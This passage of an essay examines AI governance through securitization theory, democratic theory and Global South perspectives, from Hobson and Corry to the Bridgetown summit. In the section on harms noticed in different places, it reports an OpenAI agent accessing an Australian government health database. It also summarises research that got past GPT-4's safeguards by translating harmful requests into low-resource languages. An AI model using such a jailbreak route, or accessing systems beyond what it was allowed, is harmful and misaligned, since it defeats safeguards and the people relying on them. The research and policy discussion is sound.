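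Hobson and Corry begin with humanity as the referent object. Colonial powers treated some peoples as "savages" who belonged to nature, and committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization. Today the word formally includes everyone, but it can still hide the differences between people. If "humanity" is creating a dangerous technology, it is easy to forget that a few companies in two countries do most of the work, and that some people are much more exposed to the danger than others. Hobson and Corry take this last point from the risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp.

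Corry distinguished threats from risks in a 2012 article. A threat leads directly to harm, like an army massing at a border, whereas a risk is a condition that makes later harm possible, such as laboratory equipment that somebody might use to build a pathogen. A government can defeat an army and end the emergency, but it can only manage risks, and they are almost everywhere. If it responds to risks with the powers it uses against threats, the emergency may never end, and those powers may reach into more and more of ordinary life.

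Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". In 2019, Bostrom considered what would happen if a new technology allowed a small group to devastate civilization, and concluded that preventing this might require surveillance of nearly everyone. He made the conclusion conditional and discussed the danger of tyranny, but Hobson and Corry still see it as a sign of where unquestioned security thinking leads. Limits on AI training could also lead to wider surveillance. As chips and methods improve, developers need less hardware to train a model of a given capability, so inspectors trying to prevent such training would have to monitor smaller and smaller computing clusters.

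Finally, Hobson and Corry doubt that the logic of national security can be applied to the planet. Sears thought that the logic stayed the same whatever a government was protecting. Hobson and Corry reply that Wæver based his theory on how states, especially the United States, talked about national security after the 1940s. That talk involved a sovereign who decides what counts as an emergency, and an "us" and a "them". There is no world government to act as the sovereign, so the states and officials who are already strongest would probably do so. Hobson and Corry therefore fear that existential security could legitimate "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", a hegemon being a state that dominates the others.

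Suppose the United States and China forbid anyone to train a model above a certain capability, stop selling chips to anyone who tries, and announce that they have done this for humanity. The limit might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it would also protect the position of the companies already near it. A university in Nairobi that objected would seem to be arguing for human extinction, although its complaint might be that two governments had set the limit without asking anyone else.

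Laura Considine goes further in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (2025), where she disputes that survival is a self-evident goal on which politics can rest. With nuclear weapons, governments have made survival depend on the threat of total annihilation. People therefore learn little from a promise to keep them alive until they know what the government intends to do, and to whom.

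### How Sears could answer

Hobson and Corry submitted their article five months after Sears died, so any reply has to come from his other work and from people who have continued it. His best answer is probably that he never treated humanity as a single actor. In another paper he asked which of eight leading states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and found that China, Russia and the United States could. He concluded that these powers have a "differential responsibility", in which those with the most power to destroy humanity also have the greatest duties towards it. On this reading, humanity is a standard by which everyone else can judge the great powers.

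Weaker states have appealed to humanity to oppose the hegemons. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, arguing mainly that nobody could cope with the humanitarian consequences of using one. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which suggests that such an appeal is hard to enforce.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, also uses the framework to criticize powerful states. He argues that the American-led international order endangers humanity because it relies on nuclear deterrence, and that a different order should replace it. It would be hard to describe this argument as a cover for a dominant state's interests.

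Two other parts of Lewis-Jones's argument support Hobson and Corry, though. He believes existential security will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. If he is right, the great powers will adopt the measures that suit them, and other people's interests will count only where they coincide with those of the great powers. He also writes that the framework dismisses the value of futures in which "advanced civilisation" has collapsed. Somebody would have to decide which societies are advanced, and Hobson and Corry's history of the word "civilization" gives good reason to worry about who that would be.

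Hobson and Corry have shown that an appeal to humanity can be abused, but not that people outside the great powers would be safer without it. A government that acts only for its own nation owes foreigners no explanation, while one that claims to act for humanity at least gives them grounds for complaint. They can act on those grounds only if some forum will hear them.

### People who cannot speak of their insecurity

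A forum is of little use to people who put themselves in danger by speaking. Lene Hansen, a Danish political scientist, raised this problem in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000) as a criticism of the Copenhagen School, which identifies a security issue by finding someone who declares it. Hansen considered women in Pakistan at risk of so-called honour killings. A woman who said publicly that her family might kill her could make the killing more likely, so she had a strong reason to stay silent. A researcher who looked only for people declaring a threat would find none and might conclude that no security problem existed. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's mermaid, who gives up her voice to live among humans.

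Hansen also noticed that the theory works best for a group with a clear collective identity, such as a nation. Women threatened in this way also belonged to families, religions and nations that claimed to speak for them, so they rarely appeared as a separate group that somebody might protect.

Her argument applies to AI. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a data platform to pick out residents for investigation, many of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. A Uyghur who publicly called the platform a threat would risk attracting the police attention she feared. The Chinese government could describe the same platform as protection against terrorism. A study of public statements would therefore include only the government's view.

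McDonald similarly argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the Copenhagen School's framework tends to reinforce dominant voices and traditional ideas of security, and so may help those who already hold power to keep it. Defenders can reply that a theory about how officials create security issues has to study officials. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the list of officially declared threats for a list of the people in danger.

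### How American texts describe AI

Two recent studies have measured how official and expert texts connect AI with security. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations or experts, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes for themes such as "adversary" or "regulation", then counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together.

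The study used Corry's distinction between threat-based and risk-based language to interpret its results. In threat-based language, an author names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. In risk-based language, an author describes conditions that could lead to harm and recommends precautions such as monitoring. Across all the texts, the code for security occurred 1,367 times, risk 1,135, militarization 575, regulation 457, threat 383 and adversary 255. Security occurred together with risk 145 times and with threat 90 times.

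The differences between individual documents are more informative than the totals. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk-based language, while a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mostly described threats.

| Share of all codes in the document | Biden's executive order (2023) | National security commission (2019) |
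|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Militarization made up 43.7% of the codes in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political matter, without the language of threat or risk.

Most of the technical and scientific texts took humanity as the referent object, but Aschenbrenner's essay centred on the United States and the free world. The texts that focused on humanity differed in tone. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, used risk-based language and asked for international governance, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as threat-based.

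Twenty-five texts are too few to represent American debate, and long reports contribute far more codes than short statements. The study also gives no measure of whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Differences between a presidential order and a security commission's text partly reflect their different purposes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept this, and consider their evidence inconclusive on whether Trump's first administration used more threat-based language than Biden's. They work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, and they thank Futerman for comments, so their study is not a wholly independent check on his essay.

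They nevertheless disagree with part of his argument, because they think the referent object matters less than how a government describes the danger and responds to it. The American government might require companies to protect their model weights purely to stop China from copying them. This would also make the weights harder for terrorists to steal, so people in every country would be a little safer. A rule that made developers remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models could have the same effect. Pursuing national security harms everyone else mainly when a government thinks that beating its rival is the best protection.

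Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based language because it fits ordinary regulation and leaves more room for international agreement. Hobson and Corry worry about risk entering security policy at all, because risks never go away. These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Aviation regulators manage permanent risks without emergency powers, and they publish rules that airlines can challenge. The danger is greater when security agencies manage the risk in secret. Trump's executive order of June 2026 comes close to this because its procedure is classified, so Hobson and Corry's worry would apply even if every document used the calm language of "risk".

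### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

If governments use the word "safety" for different things, an agreement to keep AI safe may protect different people in each country. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested whether governments use the word differently, using official texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 tokens, or roughly 15 words. They then built a network of terms for each jurisdiction and calculated how closely other terms were associated with "safety", or with *anquan* in Chinese.

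Their measure of association compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If *P*(*x*) is the share of windows containing one term, *P*(*y*) the share containing the other and *P*(*x*,*y*) the share containing both, the score is:

log [*P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))] ÷ −log *P*(*x*,*y*)

A score of 0 means that the terms occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always occur together.

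| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
| Term with the most links in the network | high risk | risk | *anquan* |
| Uses of "safety" or *anquan* | 154 | 26 | 196 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The European Union treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, much like a medical device. The United States treats it as an engineered system that should work reliably. China treats it as part of the infrastructure of society, which the state has to keep stable. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that talks can fail even when everyone sincerely wants to agree.

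The European result has a solid basis, because the word "health" occurs 83 times in those texts. The American result is very fragile. A single use of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and the study counts 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability". Each word therefore seems to occur only once in the American collection, close to the word "safety". One sentence could have produced the finding that Americans understand safety as robustness and reliability. The Chinese link between safety and stability has more support, but its 135 windows could come from as few as nine uses.

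Guo and Zhang do not report how many documents they collected, so it is hard to know what the American texts represent. They compare "safety" with the broader *anquan*, so they were likely from the start to find some connection with stability. They acknowledge that policy texts do not show what officials do. The study makes it plausible that the three governments mean different things by safety, but it doesn't show that they could never agree. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of security, but they still agreed on what counted as a nuclear test in the atmosphere.

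Neither study could have found the people Hansen wrote about, because both examine texts by governments, recognised experts and large news organizations. Such texts can show whom these groups say they are protecting, but not who else is in danger.

### The renaming of the British institute

The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute shows how the answer to "who is being protected?" can change while much of the work stays the same. The British government set up the institute in November 2023 to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would help to protect the citizens of Britain and its allies from people who would use AI against their institutions, democratic values and way of life.

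In the terms of securitization theory, Kyle was the actor. The referent object changed from humanity as well as the United Kingdom to Britain, its allies and their way of life. Under the old mission, the threat was unexpected advances in the technology, whereas Kyle spoke mainly of hostile people using it. The government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's subjects, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

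The old mission covered a Kenyan who might suffer from an AI-designed pathogen, but Kyle's description does not. A British citizen whom a biased algorithm wrongly accuses of benefit fraud is in the protected group, but her problem is outside the institute's focus. She can still turn to other British regulators that deal with discrimination.

The new name changed less than these descriptions might suggest. Kyle said the institute's work would continue, and it still tests frontier models for dangers that would also affect other countries. This supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that the measures matter more than the referent object. The wording could start to matter when money is short, because an institute that exists to protect Britain and its allies has no obvious reason to pay for tests that mainly benefit Kenya.

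### Whether securitization theory is itself Eurocentric

In *Is Securitization Theory Racist?* (2019), Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit claimed that Eurocentrism, "methodological whiteness" and antiblack racism structure the Copenhagen School's theory. Much of their case concerns "normal politics", the ordinary debate that securitization interrupts. They argued that the theory treats this debate as the achievement of a civilized Europe and securitization as a fall back into disorder, with Africa as the model of that disorder. They also traced the theory to Thomas Hobbes's idea of a violent state of nature.

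Wæver and Buzan, the theory's two main founders, rejected all of this in a short reply and a much longer online document. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, they call the accusation libellous and accuse Howell and Richter-Montpetit of serious misquotation. They say that two of the three longest quotations come from a passage in which they and de Wilde set out an opponent's view in order to reject it. The third, they say, is by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, whose words Wæver used as an epigraph to an article and the critics attributed to him. They also say they discussed Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" as an example of securitization, without endorsing it.

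They also argue that a theory that says little about racism may still be useful for studying it, and they cite researchers who have used securitization theory for this purpose. The theory's terms apply to a politician who presents migrants as a threat to a white nation just as they apply to any other securitizing actor.

If Wæver and Buzan describe the quotations accurately, the claim that racism lies at the foundation of the theory is much weaker. A narrower criticism still holds because it doesn't depend on those passages. Scholars using the theory need some idea of normal politics to recognise an exception, and its founders developed the theory mainly from European and American experience. Claire Wilkinson raised this problem in a 2007 study of Kyrgyzstan, where she found that Western assumptions about state and society fitted poorly. Juha Vuori, however, showed in 2008 that the theory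 could explain Chinese politics if scholars dropped the assumption that securitization belongs to democracies, since even authoritarian governments often want some audience to accept their reasons.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. In China, companies already have to file many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, and Guo and Zhang found "filing" among the terms most closely associated with *anquan*. The two requirements are not identical, but a researcher who took American practice as normal could easily mistake a routine Chinese procedure for an emergency measure.

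## The democratic case: a say for everyone exposed to the risk

Scholars of critical security studies are better at finding people whom a security policy ignores than at explaining how to include them. Some democratic theorists answer that everyone exposed to the dangers of AI should have a say in the rules. They can argue that it is wrong to impose a risk on people without asking them, that people in different places notice different harms, and that rules fail without the cooperation of those who have to carry them out. These arguments justify different kinds of participation for different groups.

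An incident in Australia shows how AI risks can be imposed on people from abroad. On 23 September 2026, the prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australians have no vote in the United States, where OpenAI is based. Their government can regulate what the company sells in Australia but has much less control over how it trains and tests its models elsewhere.

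### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It descends from a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all must be approved by all", which Edward I of England quoted when he summoned a parliament in 1295. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about the value of democracy, that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives and are likely to be at the mercy of forces they cannot control without one.

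Most states give the vote to their own citizens instead. This is a reasonable substitute as long as a decision's effects stay mostly inside the country that makes it. It works badly for frontier models, because a model trained in one country can do damage in any other.

It is hard to know whom a decision affects. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), pointed out that giving a vote to everyone the decision actually affects is circular. Suppose the United States must decide whether to allow a dangerous training run. If it refuses, foreigners face no new risk and need no vote, but if it agrees, they all need one. Nobody can list the voters until the decision has been made, and the decision may depend on who votes.

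Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But the possible outcomes depend on which proposals reach the agenda, and somebody has to choose the proposals too. He therefore included everyone whom any possible decision on any possible proposal might affect, which gives nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this as the only coherent reading but concludes that it defeats the purpose, because theorists wanted the principle to set the boundaries between groups of voters.

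Goodin's result is less absurd than it sounds when applied to the worst dangers of AI, because a pathogen designed with a frontier model could reach any country, which exposes everyone to the risk. The result is much harder to accept for a Brazilian rule on credit scoring. Goodin also considered alternatives to a vote for outsiders, such as a right to compensation when another country's decision harms them. Compensation would suit a hacked database better than a pandemic, because a pandemic could kill the people entitled to it.

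### The narrower principle

Many theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, under which only people who must obey a law are entitled to vote on it. This gives far fewer people a vote than counting everyone affected, and it fits existing states fairly well. It also reflects the special power a state has over the people it commands, whom it can fine and imprison. Affecting someone's interests is much more ordinary. A baker who opens a shop may ruin the baker across the road, but nobody thinks the established baker should have had a vote on the opening.

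Applied to frontier AI, the narrower principle gives a say to the wrong people. A law requiring tests before release binds developers, so they would have a claim to vote on it, while a Kenyan who might die in an AI accident would have none. American export controls bind foreign companies that buy American chips, so the owner of a data centre in Malaysia would have a better claim to a say in American policy than neighbours whose bank had been attacked by an AI agent.

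Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the narrower principle sympathetically but still find serious difficulties with it. They suggest treating the people who must obey a rule as one group among all those it affects, which would include the Kenyan again.

### Erman and Furendal on legitimacy

In 2022, the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal asked what would make the global governance of AI legitimate. They objected that people usually judge it only by its outcomes. A committee of engineers might prevent every accident and still have no right to govern anybody. They concluded that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires.

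They developed the point with Jonas Tallberg and others in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The public could have its say directly, through open consultation, or indirectly, through representatives. The kind of body that makes the rules and the source of its authority also matter. An expert agency could probably pass this test if elected governments had given it the job and could take the job away. The White House accord of September 2026 would probably fail, because it rests on promises by the companies and gives people outside the United States no part.

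*Democratising AI* (2023) defines legitimacy more loosely, as people accepting that the process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the decision. This has the advantage that a survey could measure it. But people can accept an unfair process because they know little about it, and Lukes would call that a success for the powerful. Erman and Furendal's stricter definition avoids this problem, although it leaves more room for theorists to disagree.

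Supporters of small-group governance can answer that people killed in a catastrophe lose their say in everything else. This is a strong reply if a few parties would act faster, but it justifies letting them make emergency decisions much more than it justifies letting them write the permanent rules.

### How the method of voting changes the result

Even if everyone should have a say, that doesn't settle how large each say should be. Suppose three invented states have to decide whether every new frontier model should wait six months for independent tests. Alder builds the models and has 100 million people, who would each lose 2 points of wellbeing from slower growth. Birch has 50 million people, who would each gain 3 points from better protection. Cedar has 10 million people, who would each gain 8 points because their hospitals and banks run on Alder's models, which nobody in Cedar can repair.

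| Method | Alder (against) | Birch (for) | Cedar (for) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes, 2 to 1 |
| Votes by population, in millions | 100 | 50 | 10 | fails, 60 to 100 |
| Votes by stake (population × points) | 200 | 150 | 80 | passes, 230 to 200 |

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends the last method, arguing that under the all-affected principle, the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. This makes Goodin's result much less troubling. Everyone in the world could vote on a Brazilian credit rule, but the votes of people it hardly affects would count for almost nothing.

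When votes are weighted by stake, a proposal passes exactly when its total gains exceed its total losses. If person *i* stands to gain or lose *uᵢ* and casts |*uᵢ*| votes in her own interest, the votes in favour minus the votes against equal Σ*uᵢ*. In the example, the balance is 230 − 200 = 30. But a large enough majority with small gains can still outvote a few people who stand to lose everything.

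The result is reliable only if the estimates are accurate. If each person in Cedar would gain 4 points rather than 8, the proposal fails by 190 to 200. The outcome changes at 5 points, so whoever estimates Cedar's exposure effectively decides the vote. Cedar has a reason to exaggerate the danger, Alder has a reason to play it down, and Alder's developers have most of the data.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises the related worry that rights based on people's interests need not be equal. A major shareholder in a frontier AI company has a large financial stake in how governments regulate it, but few democrats would want to give him extra votes. A defender of the principle could count only basic interests, such as health and physical safety, but people would then have to agree on which interests are basic.

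Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a compromise that gives everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as she likes. Cedar's citizens could save their votes for decisions about AI. Angell and Huseby reject the proposal. One reason to share their doubts is that a person exposed to many dangers would have to divide her votes among many decisions, leaving few for each.

Existing institutions mostly use one of the first two methods or a mixture of both. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. Most European Union laws need the support of 55% of the member states, containing at least 65% of the Union's population. The invented proposal would meet the member-state requirement but not the population requirement, because Birch and Cedar contain only 37.5% of the people.

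### Whether a government's seat gives its people a voice

In the table, the governments of Birch and Cedar vote the way their people would. If Birch's ministers instead earned fees from one of Alder's data centres and voted against the tests, the proposal would fail under every method, by 2 to 1, 150 to 10 and 350 to 80. Weighting the vote by stake would make matters worse for the people of Birch, because their exposure to the risk would give their ministers more votes to cast against the tests they want.

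The United States has used a version of this objection against the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (AP, 2026). Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Russia and China voted for the panel, but so did America's allies in Europe and Asia.

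Lovelace's worry is reasonable, but excluding a country's government gives its people no voice either. The worry is also not a reason to prefer a smaller group, because seven months later Washington announced its own AI dialogue with Beijing, where Chinese citizens are still represented by negotiators they cannot vote out.

How much a government's seat helps its people depends on where the harm comes from. An unelected government can represent its people tolerably well on keeping foreign AI agents out of the country's banks, because it usually shares that interest. But it cannot represent them against its own police, and the Uyghurs whom officials picked out with a data platform would gain nothing from China having a larger vote. People facing harms of this kind need ways to defend their interests without relying on their government, such as independent courts, organisations abroad that can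 safely speak for them, or direct consultation.

### People in different places notice different harms

The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on anyone having a right to a say. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson drew on Bina Agarwal's research into village forestry groups in South Asia. Men ran many of the groups and restricted the gathering of firewood, but women gathered the wood and knew best what the forest could spare. By leaving the women out, the men made a worse rule, and some women had to break it to cook.

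Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism of research on existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They described an influential "techno-utopian approach", which combines the study of how humanity might die out with the view that it should become a vast and technologically advanced civilization. Most people have never been asked whether they want this. Those who do will regard a comfortable humanity that stops advancing as a catastrophe, but others, such as a farmer in Malawi, may not.

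Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of what could cause it. They also recommended that the field recruit people from more backgrounds and make its policy proposals more democratic. Their case is strongest on questions of value, where experts on risk have no special authority, and weaker on questions of fact that a vote cannot settle, such as whether a model can design a pathogen.

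The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, also objected to the narrowness of AI safety, but on different grounds. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, they observed that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means studying a system's risks within the social systems it belongs to. For example, a medical chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still harm patients in a clinic where the one nurse has no time to check its advice.

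According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, says that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Weak performance in a language can also endanger people who don't speak it. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages that have little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, while the same requests in English almost never worked.

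This supports testing in more languages, but the three researchers who found the problem worked at an American university, used Google Translate, and gave Zulu speakers no say. What affected people know is therefore a better reason to consult them than to give them a vote. A vote could still help indirectly, because a company or ministry has more reason to listen to people who can block its plans.

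A common objection is that ordinary people know too little about AI to govern it. AISIG's *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, a blog post from an AI safety group, replies that experts also have blind spots, including commercial interests and a lack of experience with how systems affect their users. It proposes combining expert knowledge with that of ordinary people. That seems right for most questions, provided each group decides the matters it is good at judging. A nurse, for example, can describe what goes wrong on her ward without knowing how a neural network works.

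### Rules that depend on other states

The argument from effectiveness would appeal even to a government that didn't care about democracy. An American rule about where AI chips may go is of limited use if officials at foreign ports ignore it. In July 2025 Malaysia, which has become a major host of data centres, began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. Malaysian officials can check a warehouse in Johor much more easily than American officials can.

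Other governments want to use their minerals to gain influence. At the UN in September 2026, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister linked Africa's mineral resources to the continent's claim to help write the rules for AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these statements.

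The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and its suspension of exports in 2025 raised the price sharply. But most cobalt goes into batteries and very little into chips, so a similar embargo would hurt carmakers long before it stopped anyone from training a model.

Incident reporting gives more countries a real role. A foreign hospital may notice an attack by an AI agent before the developer does. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six, according to World Bank figures cited by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). An attack on a poorer country could go unreported, and the developer might release the same system elsewhere. Helping poorer countries detect attacks would therefore protect richer ones as well.

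The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, is a precedent for giving necessary states a seat. Its governing board reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's founders counted uranium production towards that status. South Africa was a large producer, and its apartheid government, which denied most of its own people the vote, held Africa's reserved place from 1957 until 1977, when the board gave the place to Egypt.

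Arguments from effectiveness are therefore unreliable support for the democratic case. They justify including states that can withhold something others need, whether or not those states represent anybody, and they give little reason to include a country that is exposed to the risk but has no minerals, ports or data centres that others need. Powerful states can also buy cooperation or compel it with sanctions, without sharing any decisions.

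### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a political version of the democratic case. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which asks for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
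- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross thresholds of capability.

The second request goes beyond presence and asks for capacity, which most countries lack.

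The 22 leaders who signed at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. More than half are European, two are in sub-Saharan Africa and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the Emirates do not hold free elections for their national leaders, so their leaders' signatures are weak evidence of what their people want. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues.

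The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch, as were India, Japan and South Korea, according to The Tribune. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin suggests that those with the most power might hold back because extending the vote dilutes the votes of people who already have it. Much of the British middle class lost its enthusiasm for reform after gaining the vote in 1832. Some of the absent governments may have had other reasons. France, for example, promoted a separate appeal, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

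The Finnish-Norwegian text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Its sponsors are flexible about who should decide. Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but wants to keep other options open. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the issue because they are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Working through them may be a practical way to reach the absent powers, but most of the countries the appeal promises to help belong to neither.

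Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the appeal misidentifies the problem. He says governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with fines in the billions or prison for executives. The two approaches are compatible, but under EU and US enforcement, most of the people exposed to the risk would still depend on governments they did not elect.

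### Mottley at the United Nations and in Bridgetown

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly on 24 September that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This is close to the all-affected principle, but applied to states rather than people.

The substitution suits small countries. Small island states make up about a fifth of the UN's members but only around 1% of the world's population, so they gain a great deal from one state, one vote. They have far less influence where that rule does not apply. In the same speech, Mottley complained that they have no permanent representation on the Security Council (Walker, 2026, *Barbados*).

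Many other governments made similar demands that week. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congo's foreign minister, said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Giving more countries a say would not necessarily produce stricter rules, however. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised in his speech that his country would not regulate AI preemptively.

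On 23 November Mottley and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres asked governments to develop within a year an inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). Gill had explained beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. The hosts' closing call contained no firm promises of money.

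Mottley's requests in Bridgetown were more concrete. Berliner Zeitung reports that she wants an AI company to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, which resembles the compensation Goodin considered for people without a vote. She also wants a switch that lets her government turn off a system it has bought, as a condition of the purchase. Barbados could write this into its contracts without waiting for a global agreement, but a seller could easily give up a market of 280,000 people. The Caribbean Community, a bloc that includes Barbados, has well over 15 million people, so its governments would have a better chance of getting the switch if they asked together.

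## The case from development and sovereignty

The off switch that Mottley wants would protect Barbados from an AI system it had already bought. Many governments in the Global South worry most about never getting the best systems, or about relying on foreign ones that nobody at home can inspect. They fear that safety rules written elsewhere could make both problems worse. Some researchers from the same regions share these worries but think their governments should also prepare for the severe dangers that dominate the debate in rich countries.

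### Exclusion and dependence

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how exclusion leads to dependence. Countries without the computing power, data and specialists to build advanced models import systems designed for other places. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, which makes it harder to collect the local data that would help these systems fit. Talented engineers often move to richer countries, which widens the gap. Okolo and Raji call the result a form of "technological colonialism".

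Suppose a Zambian hospital uses an American model, over the internet, to decide which patients a doctor should see first. If the developer changes the model and its advice gets worse, the doctors may notice, but neither they nor the health ministry can examine the training data or the weights to find out why. The developer could also raise the price or withdraw the service. The loss of access to American models in June 2026 showed that losing the service is a real danger.

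The hospital could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Nobody could then cut off its access, but the hospital would still know little about the training data and would need chips to run the model. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives figures showing that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. The paper adds that this shortage also affects safety, because African researchers struggle to run the automated tests that safety institutes use on frontier models.

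More data centres will help only partly if foreign companies own them. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft is expanding on the continent with the Emirati company G42. Segun and colleagues want digital sovereignty, meaning African control of the continent's own technology infrastructure. Replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one gives a country some bargaining power but not much control over that infrastructure.

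In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) fear that an economy run largely by advanced AI might have no use for many people, which they consider worse than dependence. Colonial economies exploited people but needed their labour. Automated lenders, insurers and buyers favour people whose identity and transactions they can verify. A market trader in Lagos who deals in cash leaves few records, so an automated lender refuses her a loan. Without the loan she trades less and leaves even fewer records, which makes the next refusal more likely.

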